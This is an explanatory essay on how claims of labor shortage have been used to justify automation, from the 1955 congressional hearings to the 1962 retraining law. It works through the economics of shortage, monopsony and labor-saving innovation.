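# How claims of labor shortage have shaped automation policy, from the 1950s to AI

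## What counts as a labor shortage, and why the explanation for a machine matters

Automation gives machines tasks that people used to do. Its promoters have often defended it with a shortage argument, the claim that a machine does work for which employers cannot find workers. Critics have answered with a displacement argument, the claim that the machine takes work from people who are doing it or would do it. American managers and officials made the shortage argument for automatic factories in the 1950s. Japanese firms and governments made it for robots from the 1960s on, and developers of driverless trucks and artificial intelligence made it again in the 2020s.

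The explanation given for a machine matters because people act on it. Governments that expect machines to fill empty jobs have little reason to prepare for layoffs, and unions that expect the same have little reason to bargain for job security. If the jobs were never empty, or do not stay empty, no help will be ready for the people who lose work. It is therefore important to know whether a shortage existed, and economists have argued since the 1950s about how to tell.

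### Shortage and scarcity

A labor shortage exists when employers want more workers at the going wage than they can hire, and the gap lasts. Labor scarcity, by contrast, means that workers are few relative to capital or land, which makes labor expensive. A country can have scarce labor and no unfilled jobs, because high wages have led employers to make do with fewer people. Shortages can also occur where workers are plentiful, if employers in a particular trade offer less than its workers earn elsewhere.

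The definition of a labor shortage has to include the wage, since nearly every employer would hire more people if wages were low enough. In *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1958) described a labor shortage as vacancies that firms cannot fill at the pay they currently offer. He wrote the paper for RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force.

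### What should happen to pay

American employers and officials complained throughout the 1950s that the country had too few scientists and engineers, and the complaints grew louder after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether the country had such a shortage, and in what sense a shortage can exist at all.

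Blank and Stigler (1957) found in *A General View of the Technological Professions* that the number of chemists and engineers in the United States grew from about 8,000 to about 610,000 between 1870 and 1950, 17 times as fast as the labor force. This growth does not rule out a shortage, because demand may have grown even faster. They also looked at pay, which is better evidence. As the economist Murray Rothbard summarized their test in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, employers who want more engineers than they can get at current pay should bid against each other, and pay should rise. Blank and Stigler looked at engineers' earnings since 1939 and did not find the rise that a shortage should have produced.

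They also showed how much the answer depends on who counts as an engineer. For 1950 the census reported 540,000, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the professional societies estimated about 400,000. Engineering schools produced only 58 percent of the people who entered the profession in the 1940s, and most of the others seem to have learned on the job. A forecaster who counted only graduates would have predicted a shortfall that employers were filling by promoting technicians and other experienced workers. But the census count included some people who were upgrading their status. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* pointed this out at the time, comparing them to a bookkeeper who claims to be an accountant.

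Arrow's reply to the pay test was that pay takes time to move. In the textbook account, a rise in demand opens a gap, pay goes up, and the gap closes. But if demand keeps rising, pay can chase it for years without catching up. Suppose that firms want 600 more engineers every year, and that each $1,000 rise in pay closes the gap by 200, partly by drawing people into engineering and partly by making firms want fewer of them. Pay must then climb by $3,000 a year just to keep pace. Suppose also that firms raise pay by $1,000 a year for every 100 jobs they cannot fill. The market settles down with 300 vacancies, because it takes 300 vacancies to make firms grant $3,000 a year. Firms that reacted twice as fast would leave only 150. In symbols, the shortage approaches

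e / [k(a + b)],

where e is the yearly growth in demand, k is the speed at which pay responds to vacancies, and a and b measure how strongly supply and demand respond to pay.

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, called this a dynamic shortage and applied the idea to engineers and scientists. It explains how long-lasting vacancies can occur alongside rising pay. It does not support a claim of shortage in a trade where pay is flat, because pay rises throughout in the model. Arrow also allowed for many linked markets, and one of his examples involves a small case of automation. If theoretical mathematicians became expensive, employers could partly replace them with more computing, which would raise the demand for electrical engineers.

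### Employers who choose the wage

Both the pay test and the dynamic shortage assume that the market sets the wage, but many employers have some power to set it themselves. Economists call this monopsony, after the extreme case of a town with one employer, though it can also exist where there are several. NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* traces it to the small number of employers in many local markets, the cost and difficulty of job searches, and the different value that workers place on the same job. Any of these lets a firm pay somewhat less than its rivals without losing all its workers.

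The economist Patrick Kline derives the consequence for shortages. In the model of Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, a firm gains p dollars a year from each worker and attracts more workers the higher the wage w that it posts. Its most profitable wage is

w = p × φ / (1 + φ),

where φ is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises the wage by 1 percent. The leading published estimates of φ average 4.5, which puts the wage about 18 percent below what the worker brings in.

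Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each worth $55,000 a year to it. With φ at 4.5, it pays them $45,000 each. It would hire anyone else at that wage, because each hire would add $10,000 to profit, so it advertises. To attract ten more people, it would have to pay about $46,000. The ten would add $9,000 each to profit, or $90,000 in total, but the firm would also have to pay each of its existing 100 workers $1,000 more, or $100,000 in total. So it keeps the wage at $45,000 and leaves the vacancies open, and its managers can honestly say that they cannot find workers.

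This situation technically meets the definition of a shortage and can last indefinitely without any rise in pay, though the employer could end it. Kline says nursing and teaching have long histories of both employer wage-setting power and reported shortages, and cites a 2024 study of Germany by Friedrich and Zator in which raising wages eased the shortages that firms reported. Kline adds that nobody has yet shown systematically that the firms with the most power over wages are the ones that report shortages.

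In *Reflections on Dwindling Worker Bargaining Power and Monetary Policy* (2018), the Princeton economist Alan Krueger told central bankers about a nurse who had sued Detroit hospitals for colluding on pay. The nurse told him that the nurse's hospital filled vacancies with agency nurses at $38 to $40 an hour while paying its own staff $30 or $31. This is one plaintiff's account, but it fits the model, because using an agency let the hospital pay more for an extra nurse without raising everyone's pay. Krueger also quoted Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, on employers who complain of shortages: "If you are not raising wages, then it just sounds like whining."

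Collective bargaining reduces employers' control over wages. *Monopsony as a metaphor for the emerging post-union labour market* (2007) argues that as unions weaken, the main results are lower wages and a widespread belief among employers that labor is short. If so, complaints of shortage could become more common as workers lose bargaining power, even though most people would take them as a sign that workers are gaining it.

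### Why scarce labor brings machines

Expensive labor gives firms a reason to use less of it, whether or not they have unfilled jobs. John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor and capital itself spurs inventions that use less of whichever has become relatively expensive.

The best-known historical case is the United States before the Civil War. In 1853 British commissioners came to report on an exhibition in New York, but its opening was delayed, so they toured American factories instead. One of them, the machine-tool maker Joseph Whitworth, attributed the Americans' readiness to use machinery to the scarcity and cost of labor. The historian H. J. Habakkuk developed this explanation in 1962, arguing that abundant land made farm work pay well and manufacturers had to match what a worker could earn on a farm, which gave them a stronger reason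 than British manufacturers to replace workers with machines.

The problem with Habakkuk's thesis is that machines were expensive in America too. Peter Temin opened the long dispute over it with *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's* (1966). He objected that if labor had been scarce relative to capital, American interest rates should have been lower than British ones, but they were higher. Alexander Field later estimated that American manufacturing as a whole used much less capital per worker than British manufacturing. Defenders of Habakkuk, among them Robert Fogel, built models in which the thesis could hold. Paul David and Nathan Rosenberg pointed instead to cheap natural resources, which worked well in combination with machines.

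James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, reconciled most of the evidence by asking which industries had impressed the visitors. These were farm implements, furniture, hardware, nails, clocks, guns and a few others. These industries relied on skilled workers, paid an average of $329 a year against $237 in the rest of manufacturing, and made only 7 percent of manufacturing output. James and Skinner estimated from census returns that firms there could easily replace skilled labor with machines and cheap materials, and that other industries could not do so as easily. They then ran their model with British quantities of land, labor and capital, and found that American industry used more capital per worker than British industry in the skilled trades and less everywhere else. The British figures are simulated because no direct figures existed for each kind of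 industry. Still, the result makes Habakkuk's thesis much narrower. Industries mechanized where a particular kind of worker was expensive and something cheap could take that worker's place, not because wages were high across the whole country.

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out the general condition. Let output G depend on the number of workers L, on other inputs, and on the level of technology θ, which costs C(θ) to develop. The supplier of the technology raises θ until the last improvement just pays for itself, where ∂G/∂θ = C′(θ). Now let L change and see how the chosen level, θ*, responds:

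dθ*/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) / (C″ − ∂²G/∂θ²).

The denominator is positive under Daron Acemoglu's assumptions, so the sign depends on the numerator. Fewer workers lead to more technology when

∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0.

Labor scarcity speeds up the development of technology that lowers the value of an additional worker and slows the development of technology that raises it. A machine that welds car bodies by itself lowers the value of another welder, so companies have more reason to develop it when welders are scarce. A better hand tool raises the value of each worker who uses it, but companies have less reason to develop one when workers are scarce because they can sell fewer tools.

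The result conflicts with a simple reading of Hicks and Habakkuk, because most standard models of economic growth assume that new technology makes workers more valuable, and in those models scarcity holds technology back. Acemoglu points out that the long rise in wages makes this assumption plausible for technology in general. Models in which machines take over tasks from people tend to meet the labor-saving condition. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) uses this mechanism to explain why countries with low birth rates saw faster growth in output per working-age adult. Acemoglu also shows that a wage floor above the market level usually affects technology the same way scarcity does. A firm may therefore buy a labor-saving machine because of a minimum wage or a union contract, even when it has no shortage of applicants.

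### A machine that outlasts the shortage

A hypothetical machine replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year: $38,000 to own, counting loan payments and wear, and $12,000 to run. When a worker costs the firm $46,000 a year, it does not buy the machine. Later, workers become hard to find, the cost of a worker rises to $54,000, and the firm buys the machine. Its managers can fairly say that it does a job they could not fill at the old wage.

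Two years later workers return, and the firm could hire one for $48,000. Had it known this, it would not have bought the machine. But the $38,000 is now committed whether or not the machine runs, so the firm compares $48,000 with the running cost of $12,000 and keeps the machine. The person it would have hired does not get the job. This is displacement, even though nobody was laid off when the firm bought the machine and no layoff notice records the loss. The machine can also displace a current employee. If orders fall and the firm must cut back, it will lay off a worker who costs $48,000 before it switches off a machine that costs $12,000 to run.

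When the machine wears out, the firm again compares $50,000 for a machine with $48,000 for labor and goes back to hiring, unless machines have become cheaper. A firm that rents its machine on short notice would return it as soon as labor cost $48,000. How long the shortage's effect lasts therefore depends on how much of the machine's cost the firm cannot recover.

Wage-setting power can lead a firm to buy machines that cost more than the wage it pays. The firm with 100 workers at $45,000 could hire ten more people by raising its wage to $46,000. Its existing workers would also get the raise, so the total added cost would be $560,000, or $56,000 for each new worker. A $50,000 machine is cheaper, so the firm will buy machines to fill its vacancies. It would be sincere in blaming a labor shortage, even though a higher wage would have filled the jobs.

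The reason for buying a machine does not determine whom it later displaces, because its running cost is the same whether a shortage, a union raise or a wish to cut staff prompted the purchase.

### Three policies and four questions

The shortage argument first affects what unions bargain for. A union that accepts the argument may agree to the machines if the employer reduces jobs only by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave or retire. This protects current members but not the people the firm would otherwise have hired.

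Claims of labor shortage are used to argue both for and against immigration. Employers who report a shortage commonly ask for more foreign workers. Caldwell and Naidu (2020) note that employers often respond to scarce labor by calling for policies that add skilled workers, when part of the perceived "skills gap" may be the wage they are willing to pay. According to Kline, admitting guest workers can prolong a shortage, because a visa that ties workers to one employer gives that employer more room to hold wages down. Opponents of immigration also start from a shortage of workers, but they argue that farms and factories will mechanize once foreign workers stop coming. The end of the Bracero Program, which had brought Mexican laborers to American farms until 1964, tested that prediction.

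Retraining is the third policy. An official who believes there is a shortage will train recruits for the vacant jobs, while one who expects displacement will seek out people about to lose their jobs. Retraining can serve both aims when unemployment is structural, meaning that it persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the open jobs, but a program with a fixed budget still has to choose whom to enroll.

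Four questions help to judge any particular case:

1. **Was there a shortage at a higher wage too?** Rising pay alongside unfilled jobs supports the claim. Flat pay suggests an employer who could have filled the jobs and chose not to.
2. **Did the machines go where workers were scarce?** If they went mainly into work with plenty of applicants, something else drove the purchases, such as a fall in the price of the machines.
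3. **Who lost work?** Layoffs are the easiest losses to count. The people whom firms would otherwise have hired, often the young, are harder to find in the statistics.
4. **Which policy did governments, unions or employers adopt or drop?** A mistaken belief in a shortage does most harm when someone cancels a safeguard because of it, or never builds one.

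## The 1955 automation hearings: forecasts of scarcity against forecasts of layoffs

In the 1930s, Americans who worried about machines mostly worried about losing work to them. In the winter of 1932–33, a group called the Technocrats, led by Howard Scott, got heavy newspaper coverage for claiming that machinery was making human labor unnecessary. About a quarter of the labor force was unemployed in 1933. A simpler explanation was that output had fallen by more than a quarter since 1929, and firms that sell so much less need fewer workers even if they install no machines. The Technocrats' claim was more plausible by 1937, when output was back above its 1929 level but about 14 percent of the labor force still had no job.

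People who accepted the displacement argument wanted to share out the remaining work. The American Federation of Labor called for a 30-hour week in 1932. In April 1933 the Senate passed a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama to bar goods from interstate commerce if their makers worked longer than that. The House never voted on it, and in 1938 Congress settled on a 40-hour standard instead. Others wanted older workers to retire so that younger people could have their jobs. Francis Townsend, a California physician, proposed paying $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month. His large following added to the pressure for old-age pensions, which Congress established in the Social Security Act of 1935.

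War production ended mass unemployment, and by 1955 the unemployment rate was 4.4 percent. That October, executives told Congress that the country would soon have too few workers and needed automatic factories to make up the difference, a claim that would have sounded absurd twenty years earlier.

### Who testified

The hearings ran for nine days from October 14, 1955, before a subcommittee of three Democrats and two Republicans under Wright Patman of Texas. Its parent, the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, had asked it to study automation's effect on long-run employment and investment. In explaining the purpose of the hearings, the Joint Committee noted that magazines were already asking whether automation was a "blessing" or a "curse." The Joint Committee's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the report that followed, called the hearings the first congressional recognition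 of automation.

The word "automation" was so new that the subcommittee could not find it in standard dictionaries. One witness defined it as the automatic handling of parts between production processes, roughly what Detroit engineers meant by it. The members used it much more broadly, for electronic controls, computers and rapid technical change in general. They thought the essential novelty was feedback, in which sensors send information back to an earlier part of the machine so that it can correct itself, for instance when a tool wears down.

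The 1955 automation hearings had 27 listed witnesses. Thirteen came from companies or manufacturers' associations, among them Ford, General Electric, Sylvania, Studebaker-Packard and the Pennsylvania Railroad. Six represented unions of auto, electrical, telephone, office, railroad and chemical workers. The rest were government officials, scientists, economists and the consultant John Diebold, an early promoter of automatic factories.

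The union witnesses did not oppose automation. They accepted that machines reduce drudgery and raise living standards. Their disagreement with the executives was about how many people would lose work during the transition and who should pay for the adjustment.

### What the unions feared and asked for

Walter Reuther, president of both the United Auto Workers and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, was the best-known union witness. Time's *Automation* (1955) reports that he described an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices one day, and warned that without planning the country would drift into mass unemployment and a "catastrophic depression."

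The example was strong because the line would have to turn out almost three times as many engine blocks to employ 117 people again, and no one expected Americans to buy three times as many cars. But an industry can add workers elsewhere while it cuts them in one process. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, made this point the next day, at a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Pennsylvania rather than before the subcommittee. Fairless said the number of auto workers had doubled in 14 years despite big gains in automation. The number of telephone operators had risen by 159,000, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950 even as dial phones spread. Time reported that Fairless also estimated that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would cost over $65,000, and hardly anyone would have a job making cars at that price.

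Fairless's employment figures, however, started from years when millions of Americans were out of work. Employment would have been higher in the postwar boom than in 1940 with or without automation. The increase refutes the claim that machines always reduce employment, but it does not show how many jobs the same boom would have created with fewer machines.

The subcommittee recorded that the unions wanted the need for retraining, relocation and severance pay to be recognized. Their witnesses also expected the workweek to become much shorter. The auto workers had just won some protection by bargaining. In June 1955 Ford agreed to pay into a fund that topped up state unemployment benefits for workers it laid off, and General Motors soon followed.

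Over the next year union leaders returned to the remedies of the 1930s. According to *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a newspaper article of March 1956, George Meany, head of the newly merged labor federation, said that industry would need a 30-hour week to provide enough jobs, although it was not yet an issue in bargaining. That June Reuther named the auto workers' aims for the 1958 contracts, which were a shorter week, more pay during layoffs, and higher pensions. In the speech reported in *Automation in U.S*, he spoke this time of abundance, with more leisure as well as higher living standards. He also urged a permanent committee on automation that would include government members. Meany wanted a shorter week to create jobs, while Reuther also presented it as a way for workers to share in the gains.

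### General Electric's forecast

Ralph Cordiner, the president of General Electric, testified on October 26, and the company printed a digest in its staff magazine so that employees could answer their friends' questions (General Electric, 1955). Cordiner argued that the country needed automation because military production depended on it, companies that failed to modernize would lose business, and there would not be enough workers to raise living standards without it.

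General Electric estimated that by 1965 Americans would want about 40 percent more goods and services, but the labor force would be only 14 percent larger. Its president, Ralph Cordiner, dismissed the idea of everyone working harder and longer, which left investment in more productive machines. He expected "a shortage of men and women" for the jobs opening up over the next ten years. Some people thought the workweek might shorten after 1965, but the company felt that demand would rise so fast in the 1970s that people would prefer more goods to more leisure. Computers, too, might keep the country "perpetually short of manpower" by opening up new products and industries.

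It is worth working through the arithmetic. If 14 percent more workers are to make 40 percent more goods, output per worker has to rise by

1.40 / 1.14 − 1 ≈ 23 percent

in ten years, or about 2.1 percent a year. American output per hour of work was already growing at something like 3 percent a year after the war. So the forecast implied no shortage at all unless progress slowed down. If output per worker kept growing at 3 percent a year, the country could have made its 40 percent more goods with about 4 percent more people, and a labor force that had grown by 14 percent would have left many people without work. To get a shortage out of these numbers, one has to assume that demand would grow much faster than the company's own estimate, or that the improvements would not come.

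Cordiner's figures also include no wages or vacancies, so at most they describe labor scarcity. Calling it a "shortage," as Cordiner did, made the problem sound more urgent and automation sound like a necessity rather than a choice companies made about costs.

Cordiner saw a limited supply of workers, but the subcommittee used almost the same growth in the labor force to argue that many people would need jobs. Its members wrote that the workforce was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and that the economy would have to find jobs for them as well as for people who lost work to machines. They added that if automation reduced the newcomers' chances, the country would have to greatly revise its view of automation. Which side was right depended on how fast demand grew, and neither had a way to forecast that.

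### Attrition as the answer to layoffs

Cordiner said General Electric tried to plan large technical changes so that attrition would absorb any job losses, and that it was "seldom that a person is put out of work by an improvement." In the previous 12 months, the company had hired about 40,000 people to replace those who left, and at least 33,000 employees had moved to other jobs within it.

These replacements came to about 17 percent of the company's 230,000 workers a year. Turnover on that scale does make layoffs avoidable, but the promise protected employees only while people kept leaving. The company could also have eliminated one job in six within a year, without dismissing anyone, by leaving the openings unfilled. The 40,000 people it would otherwise have hired would have lost out, with no layoff to protest to Congress. This was not happening in 1955, since General Electric was growing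 and had tripled its workforce since 1939.

Cordiner offered the company's jet engine plant at Evendale, Ohio, as an example. In 1952 about 30 young women there did calculations by hand. Three years after a computer arrived, 20 women were still doing so, another 40 worked as programmers, and about 50 men analyzed problems, wrote programs and ran the night shifts. This was a gain of about 80 jobs, most of them better paid. It was an early case of a computer taking over a task without reducing employment. Engineers could now test thousands of designs on paper, so they asked for far more calculations. But Evendale was making engines for the Air Force, and few other employers had a customer whose demand was growing like that.

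The company's price data support the same mechanism in consumer goods. An automatic washer that cost $394.95 in 1950 cost $279.95 in 1955, and Cordiner credited much of the price reduction across the product line to more automatic production. Lower prices bring more buyers, and supplying them requires more workers. The number of added workers depends on how strongly buyers respond, and that response is limited because a household that owns a washer doesn't need a second one.

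Cordiner's argument that automation would steady the economy is harder to accept. He expected companies to plan automation years ahead and keep investing through dips in sales. He also argued that the machines' high fixed cost would give companies an incentive to keep them running. That incentive is real, but when orders fall, a company that has already paid for its machines cuts workers first, so the same fixed costs can make employment less steady. Cordiner answered that managers would work harder at planning and marketing to keep demand up, but managers had little power over a national recession.

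According to the digest, Cordiner asked for tax and other economic policies that would encourage business to invest in research and productivity. He did not ask for a program to help displaced workers. The policies he requested would also have benefited his company, which sold industrial controls and motors.

### The November findings

The subcommittee submitted its report on November 25, four weeks after the hearings ended. Its members said they had set aside normal differences of emphasis to agree as far as they could, and they made concessions to both sides.

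The report on the hearings said the "most disturbing thing" to come out of them was the near-unanimous conclusion of witnesses that the nation faced a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labor. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war and now ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, testified that the shortage had already arrived. Much of the evidence was a comparison with the Soviet Union, which was graduating engineers at nearly twice the American rate and technicians at 30 or 40 times the rate. Representative Melvin Price's Subcommittee on Research and Development told the same Congress that the country was in "desperate danger" of falling behind the Soviet world in training such people.

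The Soviet numbers may have been a good reason to train more engineers for defense, but they don't show whether American employers had jobs they could not fill. Two years later, Blank and Stigler looked at pay, a better test, and found no sign of a shortage of engineers. One witness, Allen Astin, director of the National Bureau of Standards, thought the critical weakness was in the high schools and said the country did not pay their teachers enough. If he was right, school boards could have reduced the shortage of teachers by offering more money.

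The forecast of a general shortage received much less weight. The subcommittee mentioned it in a discussion of the workweek, which had fallen from about 60 hours at the turn of the century to 45 in the mid-1920s and 40 in 1955. Most industrial witnesses thought new products would keep people working about as long as before, and some foresaw "a distinct shortage of labor supply" if industry was to meet demand. The union witnesses expected a shorter week. The subcommittee did not endorse either view, but hoped Americans would treat the length of the week as a choice between leisure and goods, not as a way to spread too little work around.

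The members took displacement seriously as a hardship for particular people and places. They wrote that a middle-aged worker whose skill became obsolete overnight had "every right to expect" help with retraining or relocation from industry, the union and society. They also worried about towns. Witnesses had told them that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, where Studebaker competed with much larger carmakers, and that the switch to diesel locomotives was partly to blame for persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania. The members warned against assuming that new industries would hire everyone the old ones let go, because new industries tend to be highly automated from the start. They were more hopeful about service jobs, such as television repair and garage work, that depended on what the factories made.

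They nevertheless thought automation would directly affect only a small fraction of the labor force and would largely spare workers such as shipping clerks, purchasing agents, salesmen and bus drivers.

The subcommittee wrote that its most important recommendation was to keep the economy prosperous so that people who lost one job could easily find another. It added that no broad economic legislation "appears to be called for" at this stage, and gave as the "very good reason" that Congress had already passed the Employment Act of 1946. That law committed the federal government to promoting maximum employment and created the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the joint committee itself. It did not set up a retraining program or any other aid that displaced workers could apply for.

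The subcommittee did not give the forecasts of shortage as its reason for holding back. The prosperity of 1955 probably mattered more, since members could see that most people who lost a job were finding another. The forecasts had more influence on the subcommittee's priorities. It called expert training the "larger and longer run problem" and treated retraining displaced workers as a short-run matter whose cost should fall first on the company concerned. It urged governments at every level to promote secondary and higher education. For displaced workers, it proposed a more effective public employment service, with special attention to the middle-aged, and local programs for towns with chronic unemployment.

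The subcommittee said industry should count the human costs of displacement and retraining against the savings from automation, and should consider the general need for jobs when timing its investments. Economists would recognize the logic, because a firm that bears the whole cost of a change will make it only when it is worth that cost. But the members proposed no law or tax to make firms pay, and a company that ignored the advice would have lower costs than one that followed it. They praised the "enlightened management" that already accepted the responsibility, but noted that some of the people advancing labor-saving machines still seemed unaware of the consequences.

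### How the forecasts turned out

The subcommittee promised to keep the subject under review, and it held further hearings on instrumentation and automation in December 1956 and on recent trends in November 1957. A recession had begun by the November 1957 hearings. Unemployment averaged 4.1 percent in 1956, 4.3 percent in 1957, 6.8 percent in 1958, and 5.5 percent in both 1959 and 1960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About a million more people were looking for work in 1960 than in 1955.

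That year the parent committee, by then called the Joint Economic Committee, published *New Views on Automation*, a collection of papers, several by witnesses from the 1955 hearings. Cordiner defended the earlier testimony. The National Association of Manufacturers predicted a narrower shortage, of people aged 35 to 44. Union contributors disputed the employers' account, and unemployment over the previous three years had strengthened their case.

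Cordiner was right about the number of workers but overestimated demand. The labor force grew by about 7 percent between 1955 and 1960, on course for the 14 percent he had forecast by 1965. Output grew by only about 14 percent in those five years, short of the roughly 18 percent needed to be on course for his forecast of 40 percent. With sales that weak, employers did not need all the available workers, and there was no general shortage for automation to relieve.

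The manufacturers' association was also right about its age group. The census counted 24.1 million people aged 35 to 44 in 1960 and 23.1 million in 1970, because few Americans had been born in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Companies that liked to draw foremen and managers from that group would have fewer candidates. But over the same decade, the number of people aged 15 to 24 rose from 24 million to more than 35 million. An employer could call this a shortage of experienced workers and still have plenty of applicants if it was willing to train and promote them sooner.

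The unions' explanation also has a problem, because output grew slowly in the late 1950s. If machines had caused the period's unemployment, output should have kept growing briskly while employment fell behind. Slow growth is what one would expect if weak demand were the main cause. In the auto industry, Reuther's own example, employment fell 19 percent, from about 890,000 in 1955 to about 720,000 in 1960, but the industry was also building about 16 percent fewer cars. Automation could account for at most a small part of the job losses, although the industry would have needed many more workers to build even the smaller number of cars with older equipment.

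Both numbers in Cordiner's forecast for 1965 were close. The labor force was about 14 percent larger than in 1955 and output about 45 percent larger. Unemployment was 4.5 percent, almost the same as in 1955, after being higher than that in eight of the ten years. The manufacturing workweek was still about 40 hours. The decade brought neither the labor shortage that the executives had predicted nor the shorter workweek that the unions had predicted.

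Workers did become hard to hire soon afterward. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent from 1966 to 1969, as Vietnam War spending prolonged an economic boom. By then the large postwar generation was entering the labor force, which was growing faster than in the decade when Cordiner expected a shortage. A forecast based only on the number of future workers would have been wrong about both periods.

Congress acted sooner on the 1955 report's concern about a shortage of trained workers than on its concern about displaced ones. In September 1958, less than a year after Sputnik heightened fears of a shortage, it passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science teaching and student loans. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, who had chaired the joint committee in 1955, was meanwhile promoting a bill to help towns with chronic unemployment, but President Eisenhower vetoed versions of it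 in 1958 and 1960. Congress did not create a federal program to retrain displaced workers until 1962.

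## Retraining law and union contracts, 1958 to 1973

The executives who testified in 1955 expected the country to run short of workers within ten years. Instead it had recessions in 1957–58 and 1960–61. In 1963, two years into the second recovery, 5.7 percent of the labor force was still unemployed.

Politicians worried most about the long-term unemployed. Kremen, in *MDTA* (1974), a history written for the Labor Department, reports that the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more was 7 percent in 1947 and 11 percent in 1960. Many of these workers lived in coal or textile towns with no other large employer. Unemployment was the chief issue in the 1958 elections, in which Democrats gained 12 Senate seats and 49 House seats. A special Senate committee under Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota then held hearings in 12 states, and in March 1960 it recommended a national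 training program.

The model for the federal retraining law was a Pennsylvania state program that trained 28,000 people in 1958 alone. An official who helped run it suggested a federal version to Senator Joseph Clark and drafted the bill. President Kennedy sent Congress his own bill in May 1961.

### Two arguments in one law

Congress cited both labor shortages and the displacement of workers in the first paragraph of the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which Kennedy signed on March 15. It found that "even in periods of high unemployment, many employment opportunities remain unfilled" because there were too few qualified people. It also found that automation, foreign competition and the relocation of industry had made many people's skills obsolete, and that government had to keep the benefits of automation from becoming "burdens of widespread unemployment."

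The two findings are consistent if unemployment is structural, and the training rules were based on that assumption. Before choosing a trainee, the Secretary of Labor had to determine that there was a reasonable expectation of a job in the new occupation. Seymour Wolfbein, the Labor Department official in charge of automation policy, made both points to training directors in *The Manpower Development And Training Act Of 1962*, a June 1962 article that presented the program as a way to reduce unemployment and to prepare for the country's future occupational needs.

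Making both arguments helped to build a majority. According to Kremen, liberals wanted to rescue people from unemployment, conservatives wanted shorter benefit rolls and a more productive workforce, and many in both camps believed that jobs went unfilled every year. The Senate passed its version by 60 to 31 and the House by 354 to 62. In *MDTA and CETA* (1996), Eli Ginzberg, an economist who chaired the program's advisory committee, recalled that several Republicans liked retraining because they had little interest in the alternative, raising spending or cutting taxes. Ginzberg had asked the Labor Secretary, Arthur Goldberg, whether the bill could also create jobs. Goldberg favored the idea, but the White House had told him that the choice was a training bill or no bill.

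Unions were lukewarm about government retraining because they thought the country had too few jobs, which retraining would not fix. They lobbied mainly for higher public spending. The building trades also feared that government courses would compete with their apprenticeships.

Congress authorized $435 million over a little more than three years. The $97 million for training in the first full year came to about $24 for each unemployed American. Trainees could draw an allowance equal to their state's average unemployment benefit for up to 52 weeks, but only if they were unemployed heads of households with at least three years of work experience. As an exception, people aged 19 to 21 could get up to $20 a week, from no more than 5 percent of the allowance money. These rules favored experienced workers whom machines had replaced. Congress dropped a proposal to pay moving expenses, so the law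 did little for unemployed miners who lived far from the nearest vacancy.

About 34,000 people enrolled in the first fiscal year, when some four million were unemployed. Enrollment peaked at about 265,000 in 1967, and roughly two million people had enrolled by the time Congress replaced the act in 1973. Men mostly trained as machine shop workers, auto mechanics and welders, and women for clerical jobs, according to Mullin's *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (2022). The average trainee spent 22 weeks in the program, according to Ginzberg. That was far too short to relieve most of the shortages Congress had listed, which were in professional, scientific, technical and apprenticeable occupations. An apprenticeship took two to four years, and an engineering degree took four.

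Researchers had trouble measuring how the training affected trainees. The first evaluations compared earnings before and after the course. Suppose a machinist who normally makes $5,000 a year loses a job, makes only $3,000 that year, enrolls, and makes $5,000 again the year after. By this method, the course raised the machinist's earnings by $2,000, though they might have recovered just as well without it. Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past*, explain that later researchers found this kind of dip in earnings before enrollment. Those researchers turned to comparisons with similar workers who had not enrolled, but people who sign up for training differ from people who do not, in ways that statistics may not capture. The economist Orley Ashenfelter, using the Social Security records of people who began classroom training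 in early 1964, estimated in 1978 that men gained between $150 and $500 a year at first and perhaps half as much after five years, while women gained $300 to $600 and their gains lasted. These are respectable returns on a few months of training, but they do not show whether the trainees filled jobs that would otherwise have stood empty or got jobs that someone else would have taken.

### Killingsworth against the Council of Economic Advisers

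The case for retraining as a cure for unemployment depended on there being enough vacant jobs. Clark's Senate subcommittee on employment and manpower heard the main dispute over this in the fall of 1963, while Congress was considering a large tax cut.

Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, testified that automation had "twisted" the demand for labor away from people with little schooling and toward people with a lot. He compared unemployment among men in 1950 and 1962. The overall rate barely changed, from 6.2 to 6.0 percent, but it rose from 6.6 to 7.5 percent for men with eight years of schooling and fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent for college graduates. Killingsworth therefore expected the tax cut to disappoint. The extra spending would create jobs for educated workers, hardly any of whom were unemployed, and employers would run out of them long before unemployment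 fell to 4 percent. In his account, automation displaced workers with little schooling and created a shortage of educated ones.

The Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, blamed unemployment on too little demand. The council did not deny that the unskilled fared worst, but a slump leaves the least educated without work even if machines have changed nothing, because employers who can choose among many applicants take the best educated. When demand rises, employers hire and train the people they used to turn away. The council also objected to using 1950 as a starting point, because since 1957 unemployment had risen at least as much, proportionally, among college graduates.

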